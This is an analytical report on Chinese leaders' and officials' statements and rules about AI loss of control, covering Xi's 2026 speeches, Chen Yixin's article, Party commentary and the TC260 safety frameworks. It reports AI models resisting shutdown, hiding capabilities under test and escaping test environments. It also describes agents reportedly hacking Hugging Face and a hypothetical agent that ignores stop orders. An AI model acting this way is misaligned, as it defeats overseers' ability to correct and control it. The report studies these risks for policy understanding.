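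Officials who summarized the speech did not treat the sentence about loss of control as a main point. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's same-day summary, *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), includes the line about human control but omits the one about loss of control. The news report in the overseas edition of the *People's Daily* also omits it, going straight from the aid pledges to the closing courtesies. The newspaper printed the full speech on the same page, so nobody was hiding the sentence, but a foreign diplomat who read only the ministry's summary would not know that Xi had used the phrase.

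### Thinking machines and a fast horse

The official English translation also changes the first of four questions that Xi puts to humanity near the start of the speech. It reads "How to get along with thinking machines?", which implies that machines already think, whereas in the Chinese they are only beginning to. *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a translation that the newsletter Sinocism edited from a draft by the AI model Claude, is closer to the Chinese: "when machines begin to think, how are humans to get along with them?"

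Xi's answer to this question is unclear. Under his second proposal, he calls for AI to be a "trusted tool", which is an odd description of something people have to get along with. He also treats AI as something to use in the rest of the speech, which suggests that the question was mostly rhetorical.

The official English also makes Xi seem more preoccupied with safety than the Chinese does. In Chinese he says that China gives equal weight to development and *anquan* (发展和安全并重). The English drops the equal weight for development, and China instead "lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development". The translators also turned the old formula "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控) into "safe, secure and controllable", apparently by translating *anquan* as both "safe" and "secure" and dropping "reliable".

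In the same passage Xi compares AI to a *qianlima* (千里马), a prized legendary horse that can cover a thousand *li* (about 500 kilometres) in a day, and hopes it will run fast and steadily. Ambassador Zhang Jun also compared AI to a horse at the UN in 2023, but his was a wild one running away from its owners.

### Inherent and secondary risks

The most technical phrase in the speech is *neisheng he yansheng fengxian* (内生和衍生风险), which the official translation gives as "inherent and secondary risks". *Neisheng* means "arising from within" and *yansheng* means "derived", so the Chinese words refer only to where a risk comes from. The English is slightly misleading, because an "inherent" risk sounds impossible to remove and a "secondary" one sounds minor.

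Xi did not define either term, but the Chair's Statement from the same conference helps clarify them. The *People's Daily* printed it beside the Chinese text of the speech, *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系* (2026). The statement's ninth point, on AI agents, calls for developers to improve an agent's *neisheng* safety and defuse the *yansheng* risks of its application. It also calls for clear limits on what an agent may decide and a way to trace what it has done.

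In the earlier example of the city that pays welfare through an AI agent, an inherent risk is that the agent keeps paying after staff order it to stop, because its training rewarded it for finishing tasks. Secondary risks include fraudsters using another AI system to forge claims and the city's clerks losing their jobs.

By mentioning inherent risks, Xi acknowledged that an AI system can be dangerous even when nobody misuses it. These risks include loss of control in the strict sense, but also ordinary defects such as wrong answers, biased decisions and software flaws that let hackers in. Xi may therefore fear runaway AI, but the phrase doesn't show that he does. His diplomats soon adopted the phrase, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs repeated it in August along with the line about human control.

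### Laws, monitoring, warning and response

Xi proposed addressing these risks with laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning, and emergency response. The last three come from his remarks to the Politburo in April 2025 and January 2026. Laws were a separate item in April 2025, and in Shanghai he listed them first.

For the welfare agent, a law might require the city to keep a way to switch the agent off. Monitoring would record its payments and its responses to commands, and a warning system would alert officials when the agent ignored a command. The emergency plan would specify who cuts off its access to the bank and who tells other cities that run the same model. This is only an illustration. Xi did not describe any such arrangement, name a responsible agency or say how dangerous an AI system would have to be before officials stepped in.

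He was also more tentative in Chinese than in the official English version, which uses "put in place" for these systems. The Chinese phrase (推动构建) means to promote building them. It is also unclear whether he wanted each country to build its own system or all countries to share one.

The Chair's Statement is more specific on some of these matters. It asks the world's leading AI companies to proceed prudently, fit their large models with the necessary guardrails and deploy frontier models safely. It expresses concern about cyberattacks on finance, power, telecommunications and transport. It also proposes international mechanisms for crisis control and emergency response, but in a point about terrorists, extremists and organized crime. None of its fifteen points contains the word *shikong*, although the seventh repeats Xi's phrase about human control.

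### How much of the speech is about risk?

By a rough count, the official English text has 1,350 words, of which just over 200, or about 15 percent, concern risk.

| Passage | Words |
|---|---|
| Three of the four opening questions (thinking machines, security, ethics) | 28 |
| Second proposal, without its last sentence | 75 |
| China's own laws and standards for safe AI | 65 |
| Closing passage on direction, oversight and loss of control | 40 |
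| Total | 208 |

The total depends on what counts as risk. The second proposal and the clause on oversight and loss of control alone make up about 7 percent of the speech. Risk took up about 13 percent of Xi's much shorter remarks to the Politburo in April 2025, so there is no sign in the speech that it had begun to displace other subjects. Its placement did change, since Xi made risk the second of four proposals and returned to it at the end.

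The table leaves out the last sentence of the second proposal, in which Xi calls on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and putting one country's security above that of others. Including that sentence would make the share about 17 percent. Xi does not name the United States, but he appears to criticize it alongside his call for human control, as in his 2023 Initiative.

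In his first proposal, on growth, Xi wants countries to encourage open-source AI, which others can use and modify, and to spread AI through every industry. He does not discuss whether openness makes control harder, though a developer cannot recall a model once others have downloaded it. In the third he says AI should not erode the world's cultural diversity, and in the fourth he asks for a larger role for the UN, common technical standards and help for poorer countries.

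Xi spent about 270 words on what China offers the rest of the world, more than he spent on risk. Much of this was about the new World AI Cooperation Organization, which Li Qiang had proposed at the same conference a year earlier. Governments signed its founding agreement during the 2026 conference. The Chair's Statement says the organization is open to all countries and exists to help the Global South develop, apply and govern AI. Governing AI could include safety, but the emphasis is on helping these countries catch up.

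All of Xi's measurable promises were also about development. Over five years China will offer developing countries 5,000 training places, set up AI application centres with six regional and international groupings, and help 30 countries use a Chinese AI system for weather warnings. He gave no figures, dates or funding for preventing loss of control.

### Was this Xi's first mention of loss of control?

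Arcesati, in *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, calls the speech Xi's "first known mention of loss of control risks specific to AI". The claim is about the term *shikong* (loss of control), and it is consistent with Xi's best-known earlier statements, including the summaries of the 2018 and 2025 study sessions. Arcesati points out that Xi used the term in January 2026, but about technology in general. On 8 July he discussed AI without using it.

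But Xi had already endorsed the idea behind the term in his 2023 Initiative and in his 2024 agreement with President Biden on nuclear weapons. In that agreement, China said for the first time that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, according to KIOS's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024). The agreement concerned AI specifically, but it covered only that decision.

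The word "known" is important in Arcesati's claim. Xinhua's summary of the January session left out Xi's mention of loss of control, and the Party may yet publish an older speech in which he applied the term to AI. On present evidence, Xi first spoke publicly about loss of control of AI in Shanghai. His earlier public remarks on AI had named only the principle that was supposed to prevent it.

### 24 September: human control and misuse at the White House

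Xi spoke about AI twice at the White House on 24 September, first in public at the welcoming ceremony and then in private with Trump. In public, he named AI first among the two countries' priorities. He said that China and the United States had the capability and the responsibility to ensure that AI's development "is always under human control", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI*.

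The Chinese readout of the private talks assigns responsibility differently. As quoted in *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026), Xi told Trump that the two sides could continue their dialogue, exchange views on risks and benefits, and "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI". The next sentence is "AI must be kept under human control." The readout still includes the principle of human control, but the joint task is now to prevent misuse, and nobody in particular is responsible for keeping AI under control.

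Misuse requires a person with bad intentions, such as a terrorist who asks an AI model for help with a weapon, but loss of control can happen even when everyone involved means well. If the two governments worked only on misuse, they could share intelligence about criminals and never discuss a model that had escaped from the laboratory training it.

The shift may mean little, since the ceremony and the talks were separate occasions and Xi had spoken of misuse and human control together in Shanghai. It may instead reflect a judgment that misuse is easier for two rivals to discuss, because neither has to reveal how well it controls its own systems. A readout leaves out too much to show which explanation is right.

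The White House had not published its own account by the next morning, so outsiders could not compare the two. They had some reason to be cautious about the Chinese version. In it, Trump says that AI "concerns the future of humanity" and that the two countries should strengthen cooperation, but hours before the meeting he had written on social media that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is".

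### 19 November: human control returns as a joint task

At their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi told Trump that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times (2026), which was relaying Xinhua. Human control was again something for the two countries to work on together, and the reported sentence does not mention misuse. So the September wording did not begin a steady move away from the subject.

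Translators again differed on *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security". The Global Times has "safety risks", while Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua as saying "security risks". Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* uses the Portuguese word *segurança*, which also has both meanings.

Xi's spoken words are harder to compare with the readout this time. His opening remarks, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, are about friendship and managing disagreements. The newspaper's source for the pledge of greater cooperation on AI is the Chinese readout. The American side had not published a readout when the newspaper went to press.

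US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the meeting to the television channel CNBC, in remarks Rediff also reported. He said the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by "SI", or super intelligence, the Trump administration's name for advanced AI. It should not be "autonomous for major military actions", he said. This goes further than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, but it is much narrower than the sentence Xinhua attributed to Xi, which asked for AI to stay under human control. An AI system that escaped from a civilian laboratory and copied itself across the internet would not meet Xi's request, but it would break the rule Bessent described only if it took part in military action.

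## What do China's security minister, diplomats and Party press add?

Chen Yixin heads the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian agency for intelligence and counter-espionage. Chen published an account of six ways AI could harm China eleven days before Xi, speaking at the White House, called for human control of AI. Chen put threats to the Party's rule first. Most of the harm he described comes from people, many of them foreign, who use AI against the Chinese state, and none of it comes from an AI system that stops obeying its operators.

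### Chen Yixin's six risks

*China Cyberspace* (中国网信), a magazine run by China's internet regulator, posted the article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, on its WeChat account on Sunday 13 September 2026, according to *中国国安部长陈一新提AI六大风险* in the Singaporean newspaper 联合早报. The Hong Kong news service 經濟通 adds in *【ＡＩ】國家安全部部長撰文談AI發展六大風險挑戰，促建立並完善安監平台* (2026) that the article also appears in the magazine's eighth issue of the year. Its main readers are therefore probably officials who supervise the internet. Chen speaks for his ministry, not the whole leadership, and his job is largely to find spies and enemies.

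In *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, David Cowhig (2026) translates Chen's title as a call for a "strong security barrier" around AI and for the technology's "sound and orderly development". Chen opened with competition between major powers. In the first paragraph, which Caixin reprinted in Chinese, he quoted Xi's instruction to keep hold of the initiative in developing and governing AI. He then set out Xi's guidance under eight headings. The first was AI's strategic value. The second was the policy for developing it, where Chen called innovation the primary driving force and security the baseline requirement.

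After that came the risks.

| Risk, in Chen's order | Who causes the harm | What AI contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Political security | "Hostile forces" and people with ulterior motives | Cheap fake video, audio, text and images, and automated accounts to spread them |
| Cyberattack | Certain countries and organizations | Fast discovery of software flaws, and automated attacks |
| Espionage and leaks | Foreign intelligence agencies, helped by careless Chinese users | Data gathering and profiling, and products that expose users' data |
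| Technological imbalance | Countries with a lead in AI | A lead that these countries protect with export controls and closed models |
| Social governance | Nobody in particular | Opaque, biased or automatic decisions that the law has not caught up with |
| War | Armed forces | Finer sensing, judgment and targeting |

Chen supported his warning about political risk with figures on how widely AI is used. By June 2026 China had more than 500 million users of AI products, and its AI models were processing over 140 trillion tokens (the small units of text that models work with) a day. He argued that with so many people using AI, anyone can spread political rumours or stir up hostility cheaply and in bulk. He called this "public-opinion war" and "cognitive war", and said it directly threatened political, institutional and ideological security. Institutional and ideological security presumably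 refer to the political system and to the beliefs that the Party teaches.

Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at Brookings, told the *New York Times* that officials might fear, for example, a faked video of Xi making an announcement, which he said could sow chaos. Infobae published the article, by Lily Kuo, in Spanish.

Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as marking a new stage in cyberattacks, in which attackers find software flaws on an industrial scale, attack and defence are automated, and AI is used against AI. In his view, attackers also need less skill and money than before, which puts China's critical information infrastructure at risk. Kuo connects this with a hacking tool that researchers in California revealed the week before, which could take over millions of accounts on WeChat, China's most widely used messaging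 app.

Chen blamed leaks on Chinese users as well as foreign spies, writing that some users feed sensitive information into foreign AI products. He also criticized "lobster", the Chinese nickname for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that became popular in the first half of 2026. Outsiders can take over such a tool and use it to control the user's device. Chen's worry about foreign products had some basis in recent news, since Anthropic had just said that the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI was passing its users' queries to Claude. Kuo reported that those queries included video surveillance linked to the Chinese military.

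Chen's warning about technological imbalance is a complaint about the United States, although he did not name the country. He wrote that "countries concerned" invoke national security to blacklist companies, restrict technology, monopolize standards and build closed-source systems. He was more direct about war, citing the American and Israeli conflict with Iran as evidence that AI had moved from a supporting role on the battlefield to a key one.

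### More Party control and more AI

Chen's first remedy was Party leadership. He wanted the Party to control both the internet and data, and to turn its leadership into effective governance of AI, according to 聯合新聞網's *陸國安部長示警AI六大威脅 強調「堅持黨的全面領導」*, a Taiwanese report on the article. He then asked for closer cooperation between ministries and a supervision platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning. 联合早报 reports that the authorities would also publish regular guidance for companies and government departments.

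Chen mostly extended what Xi had already told the Politburo about monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He added an emphasis on the Party's own role and tied these measures to his ministry's usual targets. For him, an early warning might concern a foreign influence campaign or a newly found flaw in a power company's software.

He also wanted China to develop AI faster, which is part of the defence if the danger is that a foreign power has better AI. His remedies include more research on chips, software and the basic principles of AI, along with shared pools of data and a national computing network.

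In September 2025, Chen wrote about cybersecurity in general for a magazine of the same regulator. According to *Security minister warns of growing cyberthreats* (Jiang, 2025), in *China Daily*, he argued that the greatest external risk to China's cybersecurity was certain countries' efforts to suppress its cyber industry and block its international cooperation. His 2026 article put political security first and a similar complaint fourth. The two articles have different subjects, so the new order may not mean he changed his mind.

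Chen's emphasis also differs from Xi's at a Politburo study session on internet governance in November 2025. CSET, an American research centre, concludes in a note to its translation, *At the 23rd Collective Study Session*, that Xi seemed to see AI more as a help to the Party's control of the Chinese internet than as a threat to it. Chen may have grown more worried in the meantime, or he may have focused on threats because his job is to look for them.

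### Does Chen describe AI acting against human direction?

Anything Chen adds to Xi's guidance would be in Chen's list of risks, because the eight headings before it restate that guidance. The Chinese text of the list does not contain the word *shikong* ("loss of control"), and Chen describes no AI system that deceives its operators, resists shutdown or pursues a goal of its own.

A few phrases come close to describing a loss of control over AI. Chen wrote that attack and defence in cyberspace were becoming fully automatic, and an attack program that chooses its own route through a network could be hard to call off. But he attributed these attacks to countries and organizations, which start them deliberately and benefit from them.

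With "lobster", users do lose control of an AI agent, but they lose it to other people, whose instructions the agent then follows. In the earlier example of a city that pays welfare through an AI agent, this is like the gang breaking in and redirecting the payments.

The passage on social governance comes closest to describing a loss of control. In it, Chen wrote about "black box" algorithms and automatic decisions for which it is hard to hold anyone responsible. This resembles part of what safety researchers call passive loss of control, the gradual handover of decisions to machines. But Chen was concerned with bias, misuse of personal data, blame and outdated laws, and he did not suggest that people might be unable to take the decisions back.

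Chen's list mentions American models and an American war but omits a prominent example of disobedient AI. In July, some 700 of OpenAI's agents hacked the company Hugging Face during a test, without OpenAI's knowledge. Chen's user figures stop in June, so he may have written most of the article before the attack. The omission is weak evidence about what he personally fears, and even weaker evidence about Xi, who had publicly raised loss of control two months earlier.

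### One article, two readings

The Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi’s visit to Washington* gave a different impression. It reported that Chen had warned that "runaway AI capabilities could threaten Communist Party control", but did not list the six risks. The rest of the piece dealt largely with rogue agents, self-improving AI and the point at which people might lose control, so readers would naturally have assumed that Chen was writing about the same thing. An unnamed American official told the paper that Chen's article reflected private thinking in Xi's government.

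Bloomberg's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) describes the danger as "abusive use of AI by adversaries". Bloomberg's reporters judged that Chen saw the risks mainly in terms of political control, technological sovereignty, foreign threats and strategic rivalry. Kuo went further and contrasted Chen's article with the American debate, which she said centred on AI escaping human control or threatening humanity. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, told her that Beijing was approaching the coming talks with Washington as a rival.

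Chen's text supports Bloomberg and the *New York Times*. The passage on political security, which both camps rely on, describes "hostile forces" and people with ulterior motives using AI. The *Los Angeles Times*'s word "runaway" is defensible only if read loosely to mean that AI's capabilities are growing very fast. Chen did write that AI was entering every part of society at unprecedented speed. But the newspaper's wording blurs the difference between a fast-improving tool in an enemy's hands and a tool that nobody can direct.

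Chan's comments on Chinese officials in general and on Chen's article are compatible but easy to confuse. Speaking of officials in general, he told the *Los Angeles Times* that China was increasingly concerned about loss of control and was watching the Hugging Face incident closely, and he cited Xi's July speech. When the *New York Times* asked him about Chen's article, he talked about faked videos and the need to repair software flaws.

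Kuo also calls the article the most detailed and highest-level statement so far of how Beijing sees AI's security risks. It was more detailed than anything Xi had said in public. But Xi outranks Chen, so the article explains a ministry's view of AI and does not supersede Xi's words about human control.

### How the Party press explained human control

Official media gave their own broad reading of Xi's words on control. On 14 July, three days before he spoke at the World AI Conference, Xinhua published a survey of his guidance on AI. It began with four sentences from 2018 in which he called AI strategic, then covered research, chips, industry and training. On risk, it cited a letter he sent to the first conference in 2018, which listed law, security, employment, ethics and government as areas where AI raised new questions. The survey did not mention loss of control, so it did not prepare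 readers for the phrase Xi was about to use.

After the speech, Xinhua published a commentary on 19 July that quoted its sentence on measures against loss of control and wrote of preventing AI from "losing control and turning on" human well-being (失控反噬人类福祉). The dangers it listed were biased algorithms, feeds that show people only what they already like, and misuse of data, though its strong language suggests a rogue machine. It also mentioned machines that begin to "think autonomously", but gave no example of one disobeying.

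In the commentary, Xinhua's reporters also gave technology ethics, data security and systems of regulation as examples of Xi's "inherent and secondary risks", but didn't say which were inherent and which secondary. They seem to have had ordinary problems of ethics and data in mind, though a safety researcher might hope that "inherent" referred to a model with the wrong goals.

In late August, an essay by Chen Zhimin in the *People's Daily* explained human control differently. He argued that keeping AI under human control means respecting people as the ones who decide. He wrote that the logic of algorithms must not replace human value judgments, and that technology must not become a tool for manipulating society or violating rights. This concerns the relation between people and machines, and it resembles passive loss of control more than anything in Chen Yixin's list does. But the remedy it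 implies is to keep people in charge of deciding how AI is used, and stopping a system that resists control would take different measures.

These writers were commenting on Xi's speech and may have known no more than foreigners did about what he meant. Their articles are better evidence of how Chinese officials and readers would have understood him. An official who had read only the Party press could reasonably have worked on data protection and biased algorithms and believed that he was guarding against loss of control.

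### "Fearmongering" and an "unrealistic delusion"

Chen's article appeared during an American debate about AI safety. On Saturday 12 September, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had published a call for the industry to slow down, arguing that AI's capabilities were outpacing its safeguards. Bloomberg found no sign that Chen timed his article to answer Amodei, and Chen mentioned neither Amodei's appeal nor OpenAI's. A minister's article for a printed magazine is also unlikely to have been written overnight.

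The tabloid *Global Times* responded on the Sunday by calling Amodei's position an "unrealistic delusion", in Mint's English wording. On the Monday Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, responded that "threat narratives" and "malicious competition" would make it harder for countries to cooperate on regulating AI. Guo's statement carries much more official weight than the tabloid's.

The *Los Angeles Times* quoted the ministry as accusing Washington of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", which is probably another translation of Guo's answer. The two newspapers differ on what prompted it. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that the ministry was reacting to an American debate on AI safety set off by a researcher's warning. According to Kuo's report, Guo was answering a question about whether China's AI industry was a threat to the United States.

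If Guo was answering the question Kuo describes, the fear he objected to was fear of China, and his answer would not show whether Beijing thinks AI is dangerous. Mint nevertheless reported that China had dismissed American warnings about the dangers of AI as fearmongering. Kuo herself wrote that the ministry was accusing American companies of exaggerating those dangers, although the words she quoted do not go that far.

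*Global Times* had a similar target. Amodei had called both for a slowdown and for democracies to keep their lead over China. He supported restrictions on selling advanced chips to Chinese buyers and other measures meant to widen the American lead by holding China back. The "delusion" was that the United States could contain China's development. Neither paper quotes the editorial objecting to a slowdown that applied equally to everyone.

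The evidence that Beijing rejected a slowdown in general is weaker than the headlines suggested, because the plan it rejected would have put China further behind. But none of the reported statements shows support for an equal slowdown, and the Chinese government had no obvious reason to volunteer for one.

### Can a government warn of danger and refuse to slow down?

For most of the dangers on Chen's list, the two positions are compatible. Suppose the software running a Chinese power grid has an unnoticed flaw that an American model could find. China is safer if its own model finds the flaw first, and halting Chinese development would not stop the American model from searching. Chan made much the same point when he told Kuo that China needed to move faster and use AI to repair its weaknesses. A slowdown would help only if China's rivals also slowed down and China could check that they had.

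Guo and Chen also agreed about American policy. What Guo called malicious competition is close to what Chen called monopoly, and both follow Xi's complaint in July about overstretching national security. Two of the risks Chen described are harder to reconcile. He objected when other countries restricted technology in the name of national security, yet he warned Chinese users against foreign AI products on security grounds. Beijing had earlier been just as inconsistent about Huawei and foreign network equipment.

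If the danger is an AI system that escapes its developers, keeping up with rivals conflicts with safety, because every developer who hurries adds to the risk. Such a system would be as dangerous built in Hangzhou as in San Francisco, and a country could not protect itself by building one sooner. A government that feared this above all would have a reason to want its own companies to slow down too, provided others did the same.

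Chinese leaders answer that safeguards should advance faster so that AI does not have to slow down. Ding Xuexiang made this point with his brake metaphor, as did Xi in his July sentence on loss of control. Xinhua wrote in its commentary that keeping AI safe and controllable did not mean putting it in shackles, and that speed and steadiness support each other.

This works as long as the safeguards keep up. But Chen wrote that AI's rapid development has broken through the existing governance framework, and that laws, ethical principles and regulatory systems "frequently lag" behind in practice (频频滞后). Chen asked for better laws and closer monitoring, and for more research on chips and software at the same time. A government in that position could instead hold back the riskiest systems until its rules were ready.

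## Do China's rules and spending bear out the words?

Chinese regulators have slowed AI down before. In 2023 companies held back their chatbots for months while the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, finished its rules on generative AI, according to *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters article in The Standard. ChatGPT was gaining users abroad during those months, so the delay is better evidence than any speech of what the Party will give up to regulate AI. But the rules dealt mostly with what chatbots tell the public. Beijing has since published a great deal about AI systems that escape human direction, but it has set far fewer requirements for them.

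### Cheap talk and costly signals

*Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), by the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel, models how much a listener can learn from a speaker who faces no direct penalty for lying. The speaker knows some fact, such as how dangerous a technology is on a scale from 0 to 1. The listener doesn't know it and has to decide how strongly to act. The speaker wants a somewhat stronger response than the listener would choose with the same knowledge.

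The sender therefore has a reason to exaggerate, and the receiver cannot trust a precise figure. Only rough messages such as "low" or "high" are believable. In Crawford and Sobel's worked example, the number of distinct messages *N* must satisfy 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1, where *b* is the gap between the two sides' preferred actions. The sender can credibly distinguish three levels of danger when the gap is 0.05, but the receiver learns nothing when it is 0.25 or more.

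Beijing and Washington both want to avoid a rogue AI, so Chinese statements about that risk can be somewhat informative. But Beijing also gains if those statements make China look responsible or weaken the case for American chip controls, so outsiders should expect them to be a rough signal at best.

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), the political scientist James Fearon described two ways a government can make itself more believable. It can sink costs by paying for something up front, such as mobilizing troops, or tie its hands by making a public commitment that it would suffer for breaking. Either works only if the expense or penalty would deter a government that did not mean what it said. Xi's July speech tied his hands slightly, since he would be embarrassed if a Chinese laboratory later lost control of a model. But he named no measure or date, so nobody could easily show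 that he had broken his word.

### An example with invented numbers

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not estimates about Xi. Of 100 hypothetical governments, 50 sincerely fear losing control of AI and 50 only want to appear concerned. Each sincere government has an 80 percent chance of giving a speech about the risk. Each of the others has a 60 percent chance, because speeches are easy to give. On average, an analyst will hear 40 sincere speeches and 30 insincere ones, so hearing a government give a speech raises the chance that it is sincere from 50 percent to 40/70, or about 57 percent.

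Now suppose that some of the 70 governments also adopt a measure that requires a sacrifice, such as banning the release of any model that fails a shutdown test. If half of the sincere governments and a tenth of the others do this, that leaves 20 sincere governments and 3 others. The measure raises the chance of sincerity by 30 percentage points, to 20/23, or 87 percent, whereas the speech raised it by seven.

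A government that speaks but then does not take the measure belongs to a group of 20 sincere governments and 27 others, so the chance that it is sincere falls to 43 percent, lower than before the speech.

Even an expensive measure may not show that a government is sincere. If sincere governments and others would both censor chatbots with a probability of 0.9, then 36 of 40 sincere governments and 27 of 30 others do so, and the chance that a government censoring chatbots is sincere is still 57 percent. A measure is informative only if a government without a fear of losing control of AI would probably not have taken it.

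### What Beijing has done

| Measure | Does it bind? | What it costs | Main risk it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filing and testing before release, since 2023 | Yes, for services offered to the Chinese public | Testing, and months of delay in 2023 | Forbidden content, then bias, privacy and other harms |
| AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024, 2025 and 2026 | No | Little until regulators turn it into rules | Nearly everything, including AI that resists control |
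| National emergency plan, February 2025 | Yes, for officials | Planning and staff time | Emergencies of all kinds |
| China AI Safety and Development Association, February 2025 | No | Little | Exchange with foreign experts |
| AI law | Not passed | Nothing yet | Undecided |
| 15th Five-Year Plan, March 2026 | Yes, for officials | A great deal, nearly all for growth | Dependence on foreign technology, cyberattack |
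| Policy on AI agents, May 2026 | In part, with a mandatory standard in preparation | Engineering work and human approvals | Agents that misbehave or that attackers take over |
| Initiative on global governance of agents, July 2026 | No | Little | Differences between countries' rules |
| Export controls on AI, October 2026 | Registration yes, licences still in draft | Possibly a great deal | Loss of technology, misuse abroad |

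Of China's measures, the release tests and export controls cost companies the most, but a government that didn't fear runaway AI would still have had good reasons for both. The texts that deal most directly with runaway AI are non-binding advice.

### Three versions of a safety framework

The most explicit Chinese government texts on loss of control come from TC260, a committee that sets technical standards for cybersecurity under the CAC's direction. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) lists the subject last among its risks, in a single sentence under ethics. The official English version warns of AI copying itself, becoming self-aware and "attempting to seize control from humans".

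The Chinese text is more tentative. In China Media Project's closer translation, the drafters write only that "it is not ruled out". Their first remedy for ethical risks was to filter training data and check outputs. That might help reduce prejudice in a hiring program, but it would do little about a program that had copied itself to another server. They also used "loss of control" to describe failures in finance or transport after improper use or an outside attack. According to DataGuidance's *China*, an overview for company lawyers, the framework was neither a law nor a national standard.

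TC260 revised it in September 2025. China Daily reported that the drafters now thought AI might make sudden "leaps" in intelligence, then acquire resources and copy itself. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) found that a new appendix on trustworthy AI lists loss of control first. In the appendix, TC260 asks for human control at critical stages, so that people make the final decision, and suggests "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. In the example of the city that pays welfare through an AI agent, a circuit breaker might cut the agent off from the bank after an unusual burst of payments.

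The 2025 version was not binding either, but Sheehan and Singer expected China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does. Four months after the first version, TC260 had published a draft list of the standards needed to carry it out. Ten days after the second, it invited organizations to help write a standard for grading AI risks. By October 2025, though, the standards from that list already in effect were about labelling AI-generated content, and circuit breakers were still only a suggestion.

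The third version came out on 14 September 2026, at the opening of China's annual cybersecurity week, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes loss of control using examples of what models have reportedly already done. Some models disabled or rewrote the shutdown script when told to shut down, and carried on. Others noticed they were being tested and hid what they could do. Others broke out of a test environment to improve their scores and attacked real systems outside. The last case closely matches the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which Chen Yixin had left out of his article the day before.

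The drafters also write that AI has begun to speed up its own improvement. They call for attention and vigilance over whether its pace and direction will exceed what humans can foresee and control. This is much closer to what safety researchers mean by loss of control than anything Xi has said in public.

Framework 3.0 also clarifies Xi's distinction between inherent and secondary risks. TC260 puts misuse and other problems of application in a third category between the two. It lists deceiving testers and refusing users' orders under inherent risks, as faults of the model. It puts AI escaping human control altogether under secondary risks, along with harm to society, culture and the environment. So a Chinese official who follows the framework would count runaway AI as both an inherent and a secondary risk.

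The framework plainly follows Xi. It refers to the four questions he asked in Shanghai and repeats his list of laws, monitoring, warning and emergency response. Section 1 also has a principle on "preventing loss of control", which first appeared in 2025. But the same section calls AI innovation the "first priority" (第一要务), and regulators are to leave companies room to make and correct mistakes.

Wen Yuheng, a law professor in Beijing, told state television that the framework is guidance but that regulators can judge companies against it (interview in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026)). An appendix on agents would give each agent an identity, keep its permissions to a minimum and require a person to approve risky operations, according to OhmyNews's *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고* (2026), a South Korean commentary. A regulator could check all of these measures, but the framework alone does not make any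 of them compulsory.

Sheehan and Singer thought the 2025 version was meant mainly for Chinese officials and companies, partly because TC260 released it during cybersecurity week rather than at the UN a week later. The 2026 version was released in the same domestic setting, but diplomats cited it immediately. On 15 September, Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun referred to it when reporters asked about American warnings on AI, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026).

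A government that wanted only to look responsible might also publish a document like this, but it would have had less reason to fill it with technical detail for its own engineers.

### What developers must test before release

China's binding controls on generative AI date from August 2023. Under the CAC's interim measures, a company that offers the Chinese public a service that can shape opinion or mobilize people must pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. TC260 set out the tests in *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service* (2024). Testers draw at least 1,000 questions from the company's test bank, and at least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those it ought to answer.

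These tests are mostly about content, as are the 2025 standards that put "core socialist values" first. In an introductory passage, TC260 told companies to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, but it set no pass mark for these. A tester would probably catch the welfare agent giving a forbidden answer about Taiwan, but no question in the bank would show whether the agent stopped making payments when staff told it to.

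Sheehan and Singer concluded that the main purpose of China's binding AI rules has been to control politically sensitive content, with privacy, discrimination and jobs as secondary concerns. The rules resemble the censorship measure in the worked example, which both kinds of government would take. They do show that Beijing can stop a release. If it feared runaway AI enough, it could add a shutdown test to a procedure that companies already follow.

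Officials have begun to widen the testing. Richard Chen's *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (2026), published four days before Xi's Shanghai speech, reports that the authorities had started work on a safety benchmark for AI models. The benchmark's targets include data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). These are real defects, but a model without them can still resist being switched off.

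Wang Zhiwei, a CAC official, said in September that China urgently needed regular professional testing to detect contaminated training data and backdoors in open-source components, and to assess the strength of models' safety guardrails, according to CNR's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026). Another expert interviewed described a system in which companies assess themselves, outside testers verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks.

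### An emergency plan, an association and a missing law

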